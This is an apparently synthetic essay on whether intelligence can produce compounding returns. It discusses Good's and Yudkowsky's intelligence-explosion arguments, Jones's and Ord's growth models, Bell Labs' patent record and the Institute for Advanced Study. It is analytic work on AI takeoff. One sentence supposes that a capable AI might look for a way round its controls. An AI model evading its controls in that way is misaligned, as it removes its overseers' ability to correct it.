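# Whether intelligence can yield increasing and self-amplifying returns: evidence from research institutions, populations, evolution and AI

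## What increasing returns to intelligence would mean

People use intelligence to make more intelligence. They train students, organise laboratories, build computers and write programs that do part of their thinking. If this work produces a better thinker, and that thinker takes up the same work, the gains may compound, or they may shrink with each round until they hardly matter. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have argued for sixty years about which to expect from artificial intelligence. The evidence comes from research institutions, populations, evolution and, more recently, AI systems.

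"Increasing returns" covers two properties that can occur separately. Returns are *superlinear* when output grows by a larger proportion than input. A process is *self-amplifying* when its output increases its own later input. Savings left to earn interest at a fixed rate are self-amplifying because the interest adds to the balance, but the returns are not superlinear because the interest is always the same percentage of the balance. Doubling a pipe's width quadruples its cross-sectional area, which is superlinear but not self-amplifying because the added area doesn't cause further widening. *Recursive self-improvement* is the self-amplifying process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, with or without human help. An *intelligence explosion* would be a large acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement.

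### Good's argument and the nuclear pile

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. An explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he wrote, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

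Good's paragraph leaves out how much better each machine would be than its designer. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 per cent better, that successor builds one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine is better than the last, but the series never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. The AI researcher François Chollet and the philosopher David Thorstad are among those who dispute the argument.

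In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's claim as a question about investment. An AI system can work on acquiring more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and each of these gives it more cognitive work to invest next time. Yudkowsky called the gains the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and asked whether they are large enough to keep the process going.

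His illustration is the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran at the University of Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reaction's growth depends on k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron gives rise to in the next generation. The reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until his team shut it down after 28 minutes.

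It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k was only 0.9946. Yudkowsky points out that if k had reached 1.0006 on the prompt neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling at that k takes about 1,155 generations in both cases, so the twelve-hundredfold difference in speed comes entirely from the length of a generation, which also matters a good deal for AI.

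Yudkowsky uses k to sort the positions people hold, though he disclaims any argument from analogy, since a capable agent, unlike uranium, might look for a way round its controls. The most sceptical position puts k well below 1, because search problems are so vast that each further step takes exponentially more work. An AI that invests an amount of work w then gets back only log(w). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, successive rounds of reinvestment return 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so the process has stalled by the third round. A middle position, which Yudkowsky attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, puts k slightly above 1, because the world economy has long reinvested its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially. AI would then raise the growth rate gradually. Yudkowsky himself expects k far above 1 with short generations. His main reason is that nobody could reinvest past gains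 from farming, science or computing in a larger, faster or better-organised brain, whereas an AI system could.

Yudkowsky also assembled a list of historical growth curves that might show which of these positions is right, but they don't all support the same one. Computing power grew exponentially for decades. The number of scientific papers multiplied too, but in his judgement the pace of real change did not rise with it. He concluded that no single law governs all the curves, because they record returns on different kinds of investment.

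### Returns to numbers, to ability and to the level already reached

The phrase "returns to intelligence" can refer to at least three relations. *Returns to numbers* describe how output changes when more minds of the same quality work on a problem. *Returns to ability* describe how output changes when a single mind gets better and the number of minds stays the same. The *speed of improvement at a given level* describes whether a field, a species or an AI system improves faster or slower as it advances.

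Evidence about the returns to greater ability, the returns to adding researchers, or the speed of progress is weak evidence about the other two. A mathematician who outproduces twenty colleagues shows that ability makes a large difference, but not how much another twenty colleagues would add. In a crowded field where extra staff contribute little, a more able researcher may still contribute a lot. Progress can also slow despite large returns to ability, if problems get harder faster than ability grows. Good's argument requires that improvement not slow as the level of intelligence rises, and most of the available statistics are weak evidence about this because they count people.

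### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that keeps two of these relations apart. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out its central equation as the starting point of several recent models of AI progress:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is research labour, the number of researchers working at once, and δ scales the productivity of each. The duplication parameter λ sets the returns to adding researchers. Doubling their number doubles the flow of new ideas when λ = 1, but less than doubles it when λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate or obstruct one another's work. The difficulty parameter β describes how fast further proportional improvements get harder as the technology advances. The equation has no separate parameter for returns to ability, so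 it can at best represent a more capable researcher as several ordinary ones.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β). If research effort, L, is fixed, this rate falls as A rises. At β = 0.5, for example, a technology four times as advanced grows half as fast. The growth rate stays steady only if L^λ rises as quickly as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A. The ratio of technology's growth rate to that of research effort is then λ/β. This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort. At r = 2, research effort growing by 3 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 6 per cent a year.

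So far the researchers come from outside the model. In Jones's own account, better technology supported a growing population, and the growing population kept research going. AI allows a much tighter connection. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI systems can do research as well as people. When efficiency doubles, a fixed stock of computers C can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour becomes L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

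dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each advance raises the growth rate. If the two are equal growth is exponential, and if β is larger growth slows down. The threshold therefore lies at r = 1. (Ord writes r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. That exponent passes 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β does, though the two numbers generally differ elsewhere, and everything below keeps r for the ratio.)

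Two sets of values show how this works out.

| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| New ideas from twice the researchers | 1.68 times as many | 1.41 times as many |
| Time for each doubling of A, against the one before | 0.84 times | 1.41 times |

The figures in the last row follow from 2^(β−λ). If the first doubling takes a year, the thirteenth takes about six and a half weeks in the left-hand column and 64 years in the right-hand column. Both processes are self-amplifying, since better software means more researchers, but only the one in the left-hand column accelerates.

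Neither column has superlinear returns to the number of researchers. In the accelerating case, doubling the researchers yields well under twice the ideas, and each proportional improvement is harder than the last. Research productivity, the proportional rate of improvement per researcher, falls by about 41 per cent each time A doubles. Progress still speeds up because the research force doubles along with A, without anybody having to recruit it. A finding that crowds of researchers are inefficient, or that ideas are getting harder to find, therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion. An explosion depends on how λ compares with β, and researchers have begun to estimate r for AI itself.

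The derivation makes some generous assumptions. It holds computing power fixed, has AI do all the research, and leaves out any *bottleneck*, an input such as experiments or time that does not grow with the rest and so limits the whole. It also models an increase in the amount of labour but not in its quality. Ord remarks that this makes it an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on becoming smarter as well as cheaper. A bottleneck could cancel the gain from smarter researchers.

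### Faster than exponential, and still finite

Taken literally, the left-hand column implies that A becomes infinite in a finite time. Its doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so if the first doubling takes a year, A passes every level within about 6.3 years. Mathematicians call the point where this happens a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. He also shows that the infinity depends on two choices in the model that have little to do with how strong the feedback is.

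One is the assumption that the speed of improvement follows a power of A. Whatever rule links speed to level, the time A takes to rise by a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed at that level. Adding up these times gives the time to infinity, and a singularity exists only if that sum is finite. The sum is finite if speed is proportional to A^1.25, but infinite if it is proportional to A log(A). In the second case the growth rate rises forever and A eventually overtakes every exponential, yet A is finite at every date. Such a rule could arise if weak spillovers between AI researchers made each one's contribution grow with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ord concedes that on this ground alone the zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow.

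The other choice is continuous time, and dropping it widens the zone a great deal. A differential equation lets every improvement contribute to the next at once, but real AI systems improve in rounds, because somebody or something has to design, train and deploy the next system before it can do any research. The *generation time* is the length of one round. Suppose the feedback is strong, with each gain equal to the square of the current level A, and A starts at 2. In continuous time, A reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If each round lasts one unit, A is still 2 at that point, and it then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first four rounds. This growth is far faster than exponential, but A is finite at any date because only finitely many rounds fit before it and each adds a finite amount.

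A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that one occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite, so no singularity occurs even if each round multiplies A by 2 to the power A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and a singularity occurs even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. If AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before because they run on the faster machines, they complete infinitely many doublings within four years.

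Rounds can't keep getting shorter like that indefinitely. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but improving its training takes months, and replacing a method of chip manufacture can take decades. In his summary of the debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Kaj Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for calculating how much the slower steps limit the overall speedup. If thinking takes up nine-tenths of a round and becomes a thousand times faster, the whole round becomes just under ten times shorter, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

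Given a minimum length for each round of improvement, Ord thinks progress would most plausibly start out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, rounds would shorten and growth would become faster than exponential. Once rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much steeper exponential, provided each round still improved the system by a constant proportion. Later it would level off as the system approached a ceiling, which might be set by its training data or by silicon chips, well below any limit on intelligence itself. Ord observes that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would deliver ten years of progress every year.

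It is hard to tell from data whether a singularity lies ahead, because the answer depends on the whole curve relating the speed of progress to the level of capability, including the part that nobody has yet reached. Suppose AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. A power-law model fitted to that pattern points to a singularity. But if the growth rate simply keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth accelerates for ever and capability never becomes infinite. Similarly, two technologies could progress identically up to a level of 1,000, after which one keeps improving and the other stops, and no measurement below 1,000 would distinguish them. Ord still counts a measured speed that rises more than proportionally with the level as some evidence for an explosion. He would also want to know whether that relation is strengthening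 or weakening, and how far the generation time can fall, and he suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Even this information would help little if r is close to the threshold of 1, because present measurements are too rough to distinguish an r of 0.95 from one of 1.05, and the two lead to different futures.

### How the scale changes the verdict

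There is also a problem that precedes measurement: nobody knows what it would mean for a mind to be twice as intelligent, in the way that 20 metres is twice as long as 10. Yudkowsky's working definition of intelligence is efficient optimisation across many domains, meaning the ability to hit narrow targets in a large space of possibilities without wasting computation. He warns against relying on this definition heavily, and it doesn't include a unit of measurement.

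Progress in computer chess can look linear or exponential, depending on how playing strength is measured. Players and programs have Elo ratings, and a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one in favour of the stronger side. Elo is the logarithm of an underlying playing strength, which statisticians define so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, while its underlying strength grows exponentially, multiplying by 1.78 every year. Ord notes that papers have called progress in computer chess merely linear, when they could just as fairly have called it exponential.

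Whether returns on computing power diminish also depends on the scale, even when the games and computers are the same. Yudkowsky cites the observation that exponentially more computing gives a fixed chess program roughly linear gains in Elo, so returns diminish when measured in Elo points. On the strength scale, the answer depends on how many points each doubling of computing power adds. A gain of 60 points would multiply strength by 1.41, which is less than proportional, while a gain of 150 points would multiply it by 2.37, which is superlinear. The dividing line is about 120 points per doubling, where strength would also double.

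Some conclusions about growth do not depend on the scale used to measure it. If a quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the test for a singularity gives the same answer on both scales. Whether growth is faster than exponential does depend on the scale, since growth that explodes on one can look steady on another. With some pairs of measures, one can go to infinity while the other stays finite. For example, a system's average working time between mistakes can rise without limit while its share of correct answers reaches 100 per cent. Ord treats the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, much like the time between mistakes. The time horizon estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured in human working time. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the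 system might still lack other abilities.

For recursive self-improvement, the most suitable scale is the amount of research a system can do. The threshold r = 1 holds only when A is measured in that unit, so that doubling A doubles the research labour. If someone records the square of A instead, the measured r doubles and the threshold moves from 1 to 2. Even large gains on a benchmark therefore can't be used to estimate r until someone has worked out how benchmark scores convert into amounts of research.

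### Yudkowsky's ranking of more, faster, larger and better minds

Yudkowsky's scattered remarks amount to a ranking of investments in intelligence, in which adding more minds yields the least, making minds faster or larger yields more, and designing them better yields the most. He expects gains from better algorithms to outweigh gains from speed, observing that the dominant species on the planet is not the one with the fastest neurons. He is less confident about size, which he says he knows relatively little about.

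The number of people ranks low because discoveries depend on one another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity, and extra staff could not have done both at once. Yudkowsky thinks an extra decade helps science much more than extra people do. He cites the 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov played an internet team of over fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far above the level of its best individual members but lost after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov read the team's discussion forum during the game, which he admits weakens the evidence substantially.

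Jones's equation offers a cleaner argument for placing speed above numbers. If every researcher and instrument ran twice as fast, the same discoveries would arrive in half the time. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the flow of ideas by only 2^λ, or 1.68 if λ is 0.75. Doubling speed therefore does more whenever λ is below 1, provided the instruments speed up too. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments that run no faster, then by Amdahl's law, thinking twice as fast speeds up their research by only a third. Doubling the number of researchers would then do more, if the new ones had their own laboratories. Yudkowsky accepts that telescopes and accelerators limit the pace of astronomy and particle physics, but he replies that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that tired people limit them more than equipment does.

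The case for size is weaker. According to Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky argues that doubling the size of one brain achieves far more than letting two brains talk. He also argues that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, although a human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. But he attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, so the comparison cannot show what size achieves by itself.

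Yudkowsky can again point to chess for evidence that better design improves performance. His report gives IBM's Deep Blue a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 a rating of 3,202 on 2.4 billion. That 500-point lead implies odds of about 18 to 1 in Deep Rybka's favor, with a fifth of the computing power. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain from software, because Deep Blue also used hundreds of custom chess chips that this count leaves out. Human programmers made the improvements, so the example leaves open whether a program could find such a design for itself.

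Hanson would rank these differently. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he argues that what a mind knows matters more than how it is built, and that most innovation consists of small gains which large communities accumulate and share. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but its progress never outpaced the rest of the world's, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding. Yudkowsky thinks the tools did too little to improve the team's ability to build more tools, because they left its members' brains unchanged. Hanson thinks useful tools need thousands of small insights, more than any one team can supply. If he is right, adding ordinary minds that share what they learn should do more than redesigning any one mind.

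## Bell Labs: thousands of researchers under one roof

Hanson thinks many minds pooling small insights achieve more than one redesigned mind, which is a reason to study places that gathered many minds. Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, was the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T from 1925 to 1984. Its staff invented the transistor, the component on which all modern computers depend. If results grow faster than the number of researchers gathered together, or if a laboratory can use its own inventions to invent faster, those effects should have appeared at Bell Labs.

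### A laboratory paid for by telephone bills

AT&T's Bell System included most of the country's local telephone companies, the long-distance lines between them, and the manufacturer Western Electric. Bell Labs opened in 1925 with about 4,000 employees, according to *AT&T Bell Laboratories Inc*. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) puts the staff at 6,000 in 1950, 10,000 in 1955, 12,000 in 1960 and 15,000 in 1965. *Memories* (Noll, 2015), an account by an engineer who worked there in the 1960s, gives more than 24,000 for 1981. According to The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary R&D Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026), the annual budget was by then about $2 billion, or roughly $80,000 per employee.

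Most of these people were not doing research in the usual sense. Noll estimates that the formal Research Area held about 6 per cent of the staff for most of the laboratory's history, or about 840 people in 1965 and 1,440 in 1981. The rest mostly developed telephone equipment and military systems, or supported those who did. The staff also worked at many sites. The best known was the headquarters at Murray Hill, New Jersey, but *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much* counts 21 major locations in 1982.

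According to *Bell Labs*, an encyclopedia entry, AT&T paid for research and network planning and passed the cost on to customers in their monthly bills. Western Electric paid to develop the products it would make. AT&T could wait a long time for research to pay off because regulators allowed it a set rate of return and it had few competitors.

Bell Labs also kept research close to the factories and the telephone network. Mervin Kelly, president from 1951 to 1959, placed branch laboratories inside Western Electric's plants, and by 1982 about 30 per cent of Bell Labs staff worked in them. Some engineers spent a few months at a telephone company to see what went wrong in practice. Noll adds that researchers had to run their own experiments, so that someone who understood the work would be there to notice an odd result.

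### From the transistor to the laboratory's own computers

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor at Murray Hill in December 1947, in William Shockley's group. The telephone network then used vacuum tubes, which ran hot and burned out, to amplify signals, and mechanical relays, which were slow, to switch calls. A small piece of solid material that could do both jobs was worth a great deal to AT&T.

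Better telephone equipment could raise the laboratory's research capacity only indirectly, through AT&T's revenue. A cheaper network might attract more calls, and more calls would support a larger research budget. The budget did grow, but so did the American economy and the number of households with telephones, and it is hard to say how much of the budget's growth the transistor caused.

Cheaper computing came mostly from other companies. Gordon Teal left Bell Labs for Texas Instruments, and Shockley left to start a semiconductor firm. Eight of Shockley's employees soon quit and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. In 1958 and 1959, engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild devised the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. IBM delivered its first large transistor computer, the 7090, at the end of 1959. Bell Labs built some transistor computers, but for general computing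 it bought machines from IBM and others, which its rivals could also buy.

Computers then changed how the laboratory designed things. In 1961 John Kelly, Carol Lochbaum and Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Labs published a program that simulated a signal-processing circuit from its block diagram. An engineer could hear how a speech-coding device would sound without building it. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began developing the Unix operating system in 1969 on a small computer from Digital Equipment Corporation, and their colleagues used it to write more software, including later versions of Unix.

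So the feedback loop closed, and to that extent Bell Labs was self-amplifying. The first cycle took about twelve years, and most of the steps in between happened at companies AT&T didn't own. Nobody seems to have measured how much faster the laboratory worked as a result. Computers also gave the staff new work. By 1982 nearly half of them were writing or supporting software, up from 15 per cent some years earlier, and much of that software ran the telephone system rather than speeding up research.

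### Inventions and patents per person

Bell Labs' reputation rests on a short list of results. Watzinger and colleagues name radio astronomy (1932), the transistor and the cellular telephone (both 1947), information theory (1948), the solar cell (1954), the laser (1957) and Unix (1969). Physics Today's *Bell Labs research regroups as parent Lucent shrinks* adds three results from before the break-up: the radiation left over from the Big Bang, solitons (light pulses that keep their shape in a fibre), and the fractional quantum Hall effect, an unexpected behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields. The table sets all ten against the years of work the staff put in, estimated by drawing straight lines between known headcounts.

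| | 1925–1950 | 1950–1965 | 1965–1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-years, roughly | 125,000 | 163,000 | 390,000 |
| Celebrated results | Radio astronomy, transistor, cellular telephone, information theory | Solar cell, laser, Big Bang radiation | Unix, solitons, fractional quantum Hall effect |
| Results per 100,000 staff-years | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ten results are too few to support a strong conclusion, and another historian would choose a different ten. Later work has also had less time to become famous. But the laboratory would have needed about a dozen celebrated results after 1965 to match its rate before 1950, and more to show increasing returns. If Noll is right that the research share of staff stayed about the same, the large share of development staff doesn't explain the fall.

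Patenting also failed to keep pace with the growth in staff. The Bell System filed about 543 patents a year between 1940 and 1970, and more than 70 per cent of them covered inventions from Bell Labs. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) gives an average of 449.5 a year between 1970 and 1981, when the laboratory was far larger. American Heritage's *Bell Labs* (2025) reports roughly one patentable idea per working day "from the start", and Noll gives one patent a day for 1965, by which time the staff had more than tripled.

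Patent counts are an imperfect measure of what the extra staff contributed. Many of them worked on software, which was hard to patent in the United States at the time, and a count gives the transistor the same weight as a new cable clamp. A federal investigation in 1934 also found that AT&T used 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

In 1950, about 2,000 of Bell Labs' 6,000 employees were professional scientists and engineers, or 1 per cent of all those in the United States. The Bell System also filed about 1 per cent of American patents, so by this measure concentrating researchers produced no extra output. But its patents were better than average, judging by citations. Those published between 1939 and 1956 received 4.5 citations each from other companies, against 3.1 for other patents in the same fields. The laboratory's 1950 staff also included four future Nobel laureates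 in physics, a number far out of proportion to its size. That might be an effect of putting able people together, or AT&T might simply have hired them.

### Whether larger laboratories get more per dollar

Economists have asked the same question about industrial laboratories in general. Cohen and Klepper (1996) review the evidence in *A Reprise of Size and R&D* and report that, within an industry, larger firms spend more on research and development but get less out of each dollar. Many readers took this to mean that size is no advantage in research. *Reconciling the Firm Size and Innovation Puzzle* notes that large firms then look irrational, because they keep raising their research spending despite decreasing returns.

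Cohen and Klepper answer that a large firm can spread the cost of an invention over more output. Clancy's *Big firms have different incentives* illustrates this with a process that saves $1 per car. A company that expects to sell ten thousand cars should pay up to $10,000 for it, and one that expects to sell a million should pay up to $1 million. The larger company therefore funds every project that would suit the smaller one, plus many that are weaker or more expensive. Its average research output per dollar is lower as a result, even if it carries out each project just as well.

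AT&T served most of the country's telephones, so even a tiny saving per telephone could justify a team of engineers, and such a team lowers the average number of inventions per head. So the decline in the average can't show that a researcher at a large laboratory was less effective than the same researcher would have been at a small one. Clancy also suspects that measurement exaggerates the gap, because improvements to a firm's internal processes are harder to observe and small firms may underreport what they spend.

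*Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (1996) provides evidence that larger drug research programmes have advantages, which it attributes to shared fixed costs, knowledge that carries over between projects, and a greater ability to absorb outside discoveries. Bell Labs, where a chemist could walk over to a physicist, might have had all these advantages. They would raise the duplication parameter λ, or at least offset the waste that keeps it below 1. But they don't establish that doubling a laboratory's size more than doubles its output, and the study also found that knowledge flowing between separate firms may contribute a good deal.

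### What happened when others could use Bell's patents

The American government sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric. The Department of Defense lobbied to keep the company whole, and a settlement in January 1956, called a consent decree, left its structure intact. AT&T had to license its existing patents to almost any applicant free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The licensing requirement opened 7,820 patents at once, 1.3 per cent of all those in force in the country.

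Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to find out how much other people could do with Bell's inventions. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of early citations. A new patent must cite the older ones it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. Both groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 per cent more than they otherwise would have. Companies could already see the settlement coming in 1955, and the average Bell patent in the sample expired in 1960.

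In absolute terms, citations rose from about 0.115 to 0.135 per patent per year, or some 940 extra citations for the whole portfolio over six years. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with only about 6 per cent for large, older companies. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had access to the patents, didn't change their behaviour, so a general boom in electronics is an unlikely explanation. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports a value of up to $5.8 billion for the additional patents, assuming that nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree.

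Innovation in telecommunications did not increase. AT&T's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a newcomer with free access to the technology had almost nobody to sell to. In the journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also find a lasting increase in innovation, but only in other markets. More than half of Bell's patents had their main use in those markets, where AT&T was not active. Some of the best uses for Bell's inventions were outside the company, regardless of how many researchers it had.

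A second lawsuit broke up the Bell System on 1 January 1984. Seven independent companies took over local telephone service, and AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance lines and most of Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active before the lawsuit with closely related ones in which it had not. After the breakup was announced in 1982, American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents in the Bell technologies (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 31 per cent). Companies outside the Bell System filed these additional patents, about 1,065 a year up to 1990.

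No intact company was similar enough to Bell to show how the breakup affected its patenting, so they compared Bell with a mix of 49 per cent of IBM's patent count, 40 per cent of Kodak's and 11 per cent of General Electric's. This mix had closely tracked Bell's count until 1981. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the mix, a fall of 24 per cent against Bell's earlier average. But the successors filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the most-cited tenth of their field than a comparable mix of companies, a rise of 37 per cent.

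If Bell's best work had depended on size and shelter from competition, it should have suffered after the breakup. Watzinger and Schnitzer think the monopoly had been holding that work back, because a company with no rivals gains little by replacing its own products. Their example is the answering machine, which Clarence Hickman developed at Bell Labs in 1934 and which AT&T kept secret because it feared that people would use the telephone less if conversations could be recorded. The result depends on how well a mixture of manufacturers can serve as a comparison for a telephone monopoly, and patents filed by 1990 are too early to show a loss of research that would have taken twenty years to produce results.

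That loss came later. Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found no major change in staff or funding soon after the break-up, but worried about whether funding would remain secure. Physics Today later reported that about 60 people were doing basic research in the physical sciences, compared with 300–400 in the late 1970s.

### Talent, money, problems and timing

Competing explanations of Bell Labs' success have different implications for returns to intelligence. One explanation is talent, since the laboratory recruited from the top of university classes and then trained its recruits further. If talent was decisive, the laboratory's record is evidence more about returns to ability than about returns to the number of researchers.

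Secure funding is another possible explanation for Bell Labs' success. Its engineers developed the idea of a cellular network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s, and The Wall Street Journal presents those decades as a luxury that only a monopoly could afford. The dates also fit the criticism, reported in the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), that a monopoly felt little pressure to introduce new services quickly.

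Bell Labs found good problems in the telephone network. Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from the Milky Way while looking for the source of static on transatlantic calls, and Claude Shannon's information theory deals with how much information a noisy channel can carry. Bell Labs also entered electronics early, when much was still undiscovered. It already had experience and patents because its predecessors had improved the vacuum tube in the 1910s. This early start would help explain why the celebrated results became less frequent as the staff grew.

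Studying Bell Labs alone can't separate these causes, because it had all of them together. It is also a biased example, because people study it for its success. Other countries also had telephone monopolies with steady incomes and difficult networks. The British Post Office's research station at Dollis Hill built the Colossus code-breaking computers, but few such laboratories are well known. A fair test would start from a list of all large laboratories, drawn up before anyone knew the results.

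### Why the laboratory did not keep accelerating

Bell Labs could not immediately turn better technology into more researchers, as happens with better software in the model of AI research described earlier. It could not copy Claude Shannon, and training even ordinary engineers took years. In the 1950s and 1960s, it ran a two-year master's programme for hundreds of new recruits annually, with teachers from New York University.

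Bell Labs' budget followed telephone revenue rather than the value of its discoveries. AT&T's operating revenue rose from $3.2 billion in 1950 to $11 billion in 1965, and the laboratory's staff grew by about 6 per cent a year. From 1965 to 1981, staff grew by closer to 3 per cent a year. An invention that cut the cost of a call didn't necessarily increase the next research budget, because regulators could make AT&T pass the saving on to customers.

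The transistor's largest rewards went to firms that made chips and computers, and the 1956 decree kept AT&T out of those businesses. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, traced the growth of Silicon Valley to Bell's liberal licensing and to the departures of Teal and Shockley. Much of the return on the transistor therefore never funded further research at Bell Labs, but the economy probably gained, because thousands of people elsewhere improved the transistor and sold the results back to Bell Labs as better computers.

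## The Institute for Advanced Study: gathering exceptional minds

Bell Labs could not copy its best researchers, but an institution can try to gather such people. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, has done this since the 1930s, on a far smaller scale than Bell Labs. In 1986 it had 22 permanent faculty and about 200 visiting scholars, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Scholars Nurture Einstein's Legacy at Institute*. If able people make one another more productive by a large enough margin, they should achieve more together than separately, and the gains might compound.

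### Flexner's design

The Institute for Advanced Study was founded in 1930 with money from Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld. Its founding director, Abraham Flexner, had made his name with a 1910 report on American medical schools. Princeton Alumni Weekly describes the idea as leaving very able people alone to come up with great things. Town Topics (2014) reports that Flexner decided there would be no classes, grades or degrees. A few permanent professors would work alongside visitors, called Members. Members are free to drop the project they applied with.

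In his founding statement, which the Institute reprints in its *Mission Statement*, Flexner nevertheless described scholars working "with their pupils and assistants" and training successors. The Institute has had the legal power to award doctorates but has never used it.

Albert Einstein and John von Neumann joined the Institute's faculty in 1933. The logician Kurt Gödel first visited that year and settled there in 1940. The rise of Nazism had made many such scholars available. When Einstein accepted, the physicist Paul Langevin compared this to moving the Vatican to America.

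### Work done before and after arrival

Einstein was 54 when he arrived and had already published special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915. At the Institute he co-wrote the 1935 paper that drew attention to quantum entanglement, but he spent most of his remaining two decades on a unified theory he never completed. Gödel had proved his incompleteness theorems in Vienna by 1931. His best-known result after settling in Princeton is a 1949 solution of Einstein's equations that allows travel into the past. Von Neumann was 29 when he joined. He had already put quantum mechanics on a rigorous footing, but the founding book of game theory (1944, with Oskar Morgenstern) and his work on computers came later.

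Much of the Institute's reputation therefore came with the professors it hired. Its self-description, reprinted by DrupalCamp NJ, a conference for web developers, lists 35 Nobel laureates and 44 of 62 Fields medallists among past and present Faculty and Members. The Fields Medal is the best-known prize for young mathematicians, so the Institute is evidently good at finding talented young mathematicians. But the count includes anyone who spent a year there, even if they did their prize-winning work elsewhere.

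Two well-known scientists thought the Institute did harm. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who worked at Bell Labs until 1976, said in a 1986 talk that, in his opinion, the Institute had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created. He thought its members were superb before they came and only good afterwards. He argued that famous people stop working on the small problems that grow into large ones, and that ideal working conditions are often not the most productive.

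Richard Feynman thought isolation harmed the Institute's scholars. In *The Dignified Professor* (Feynman and Leighton, 1985), he recalls that the "great minds" he saw there in the 1940s had no students to question them and no contact with experimenters. In his view, when ideas stopped coming, they had nothing else to do and felt guilty or depressed. He says he would never take a job without teaching.

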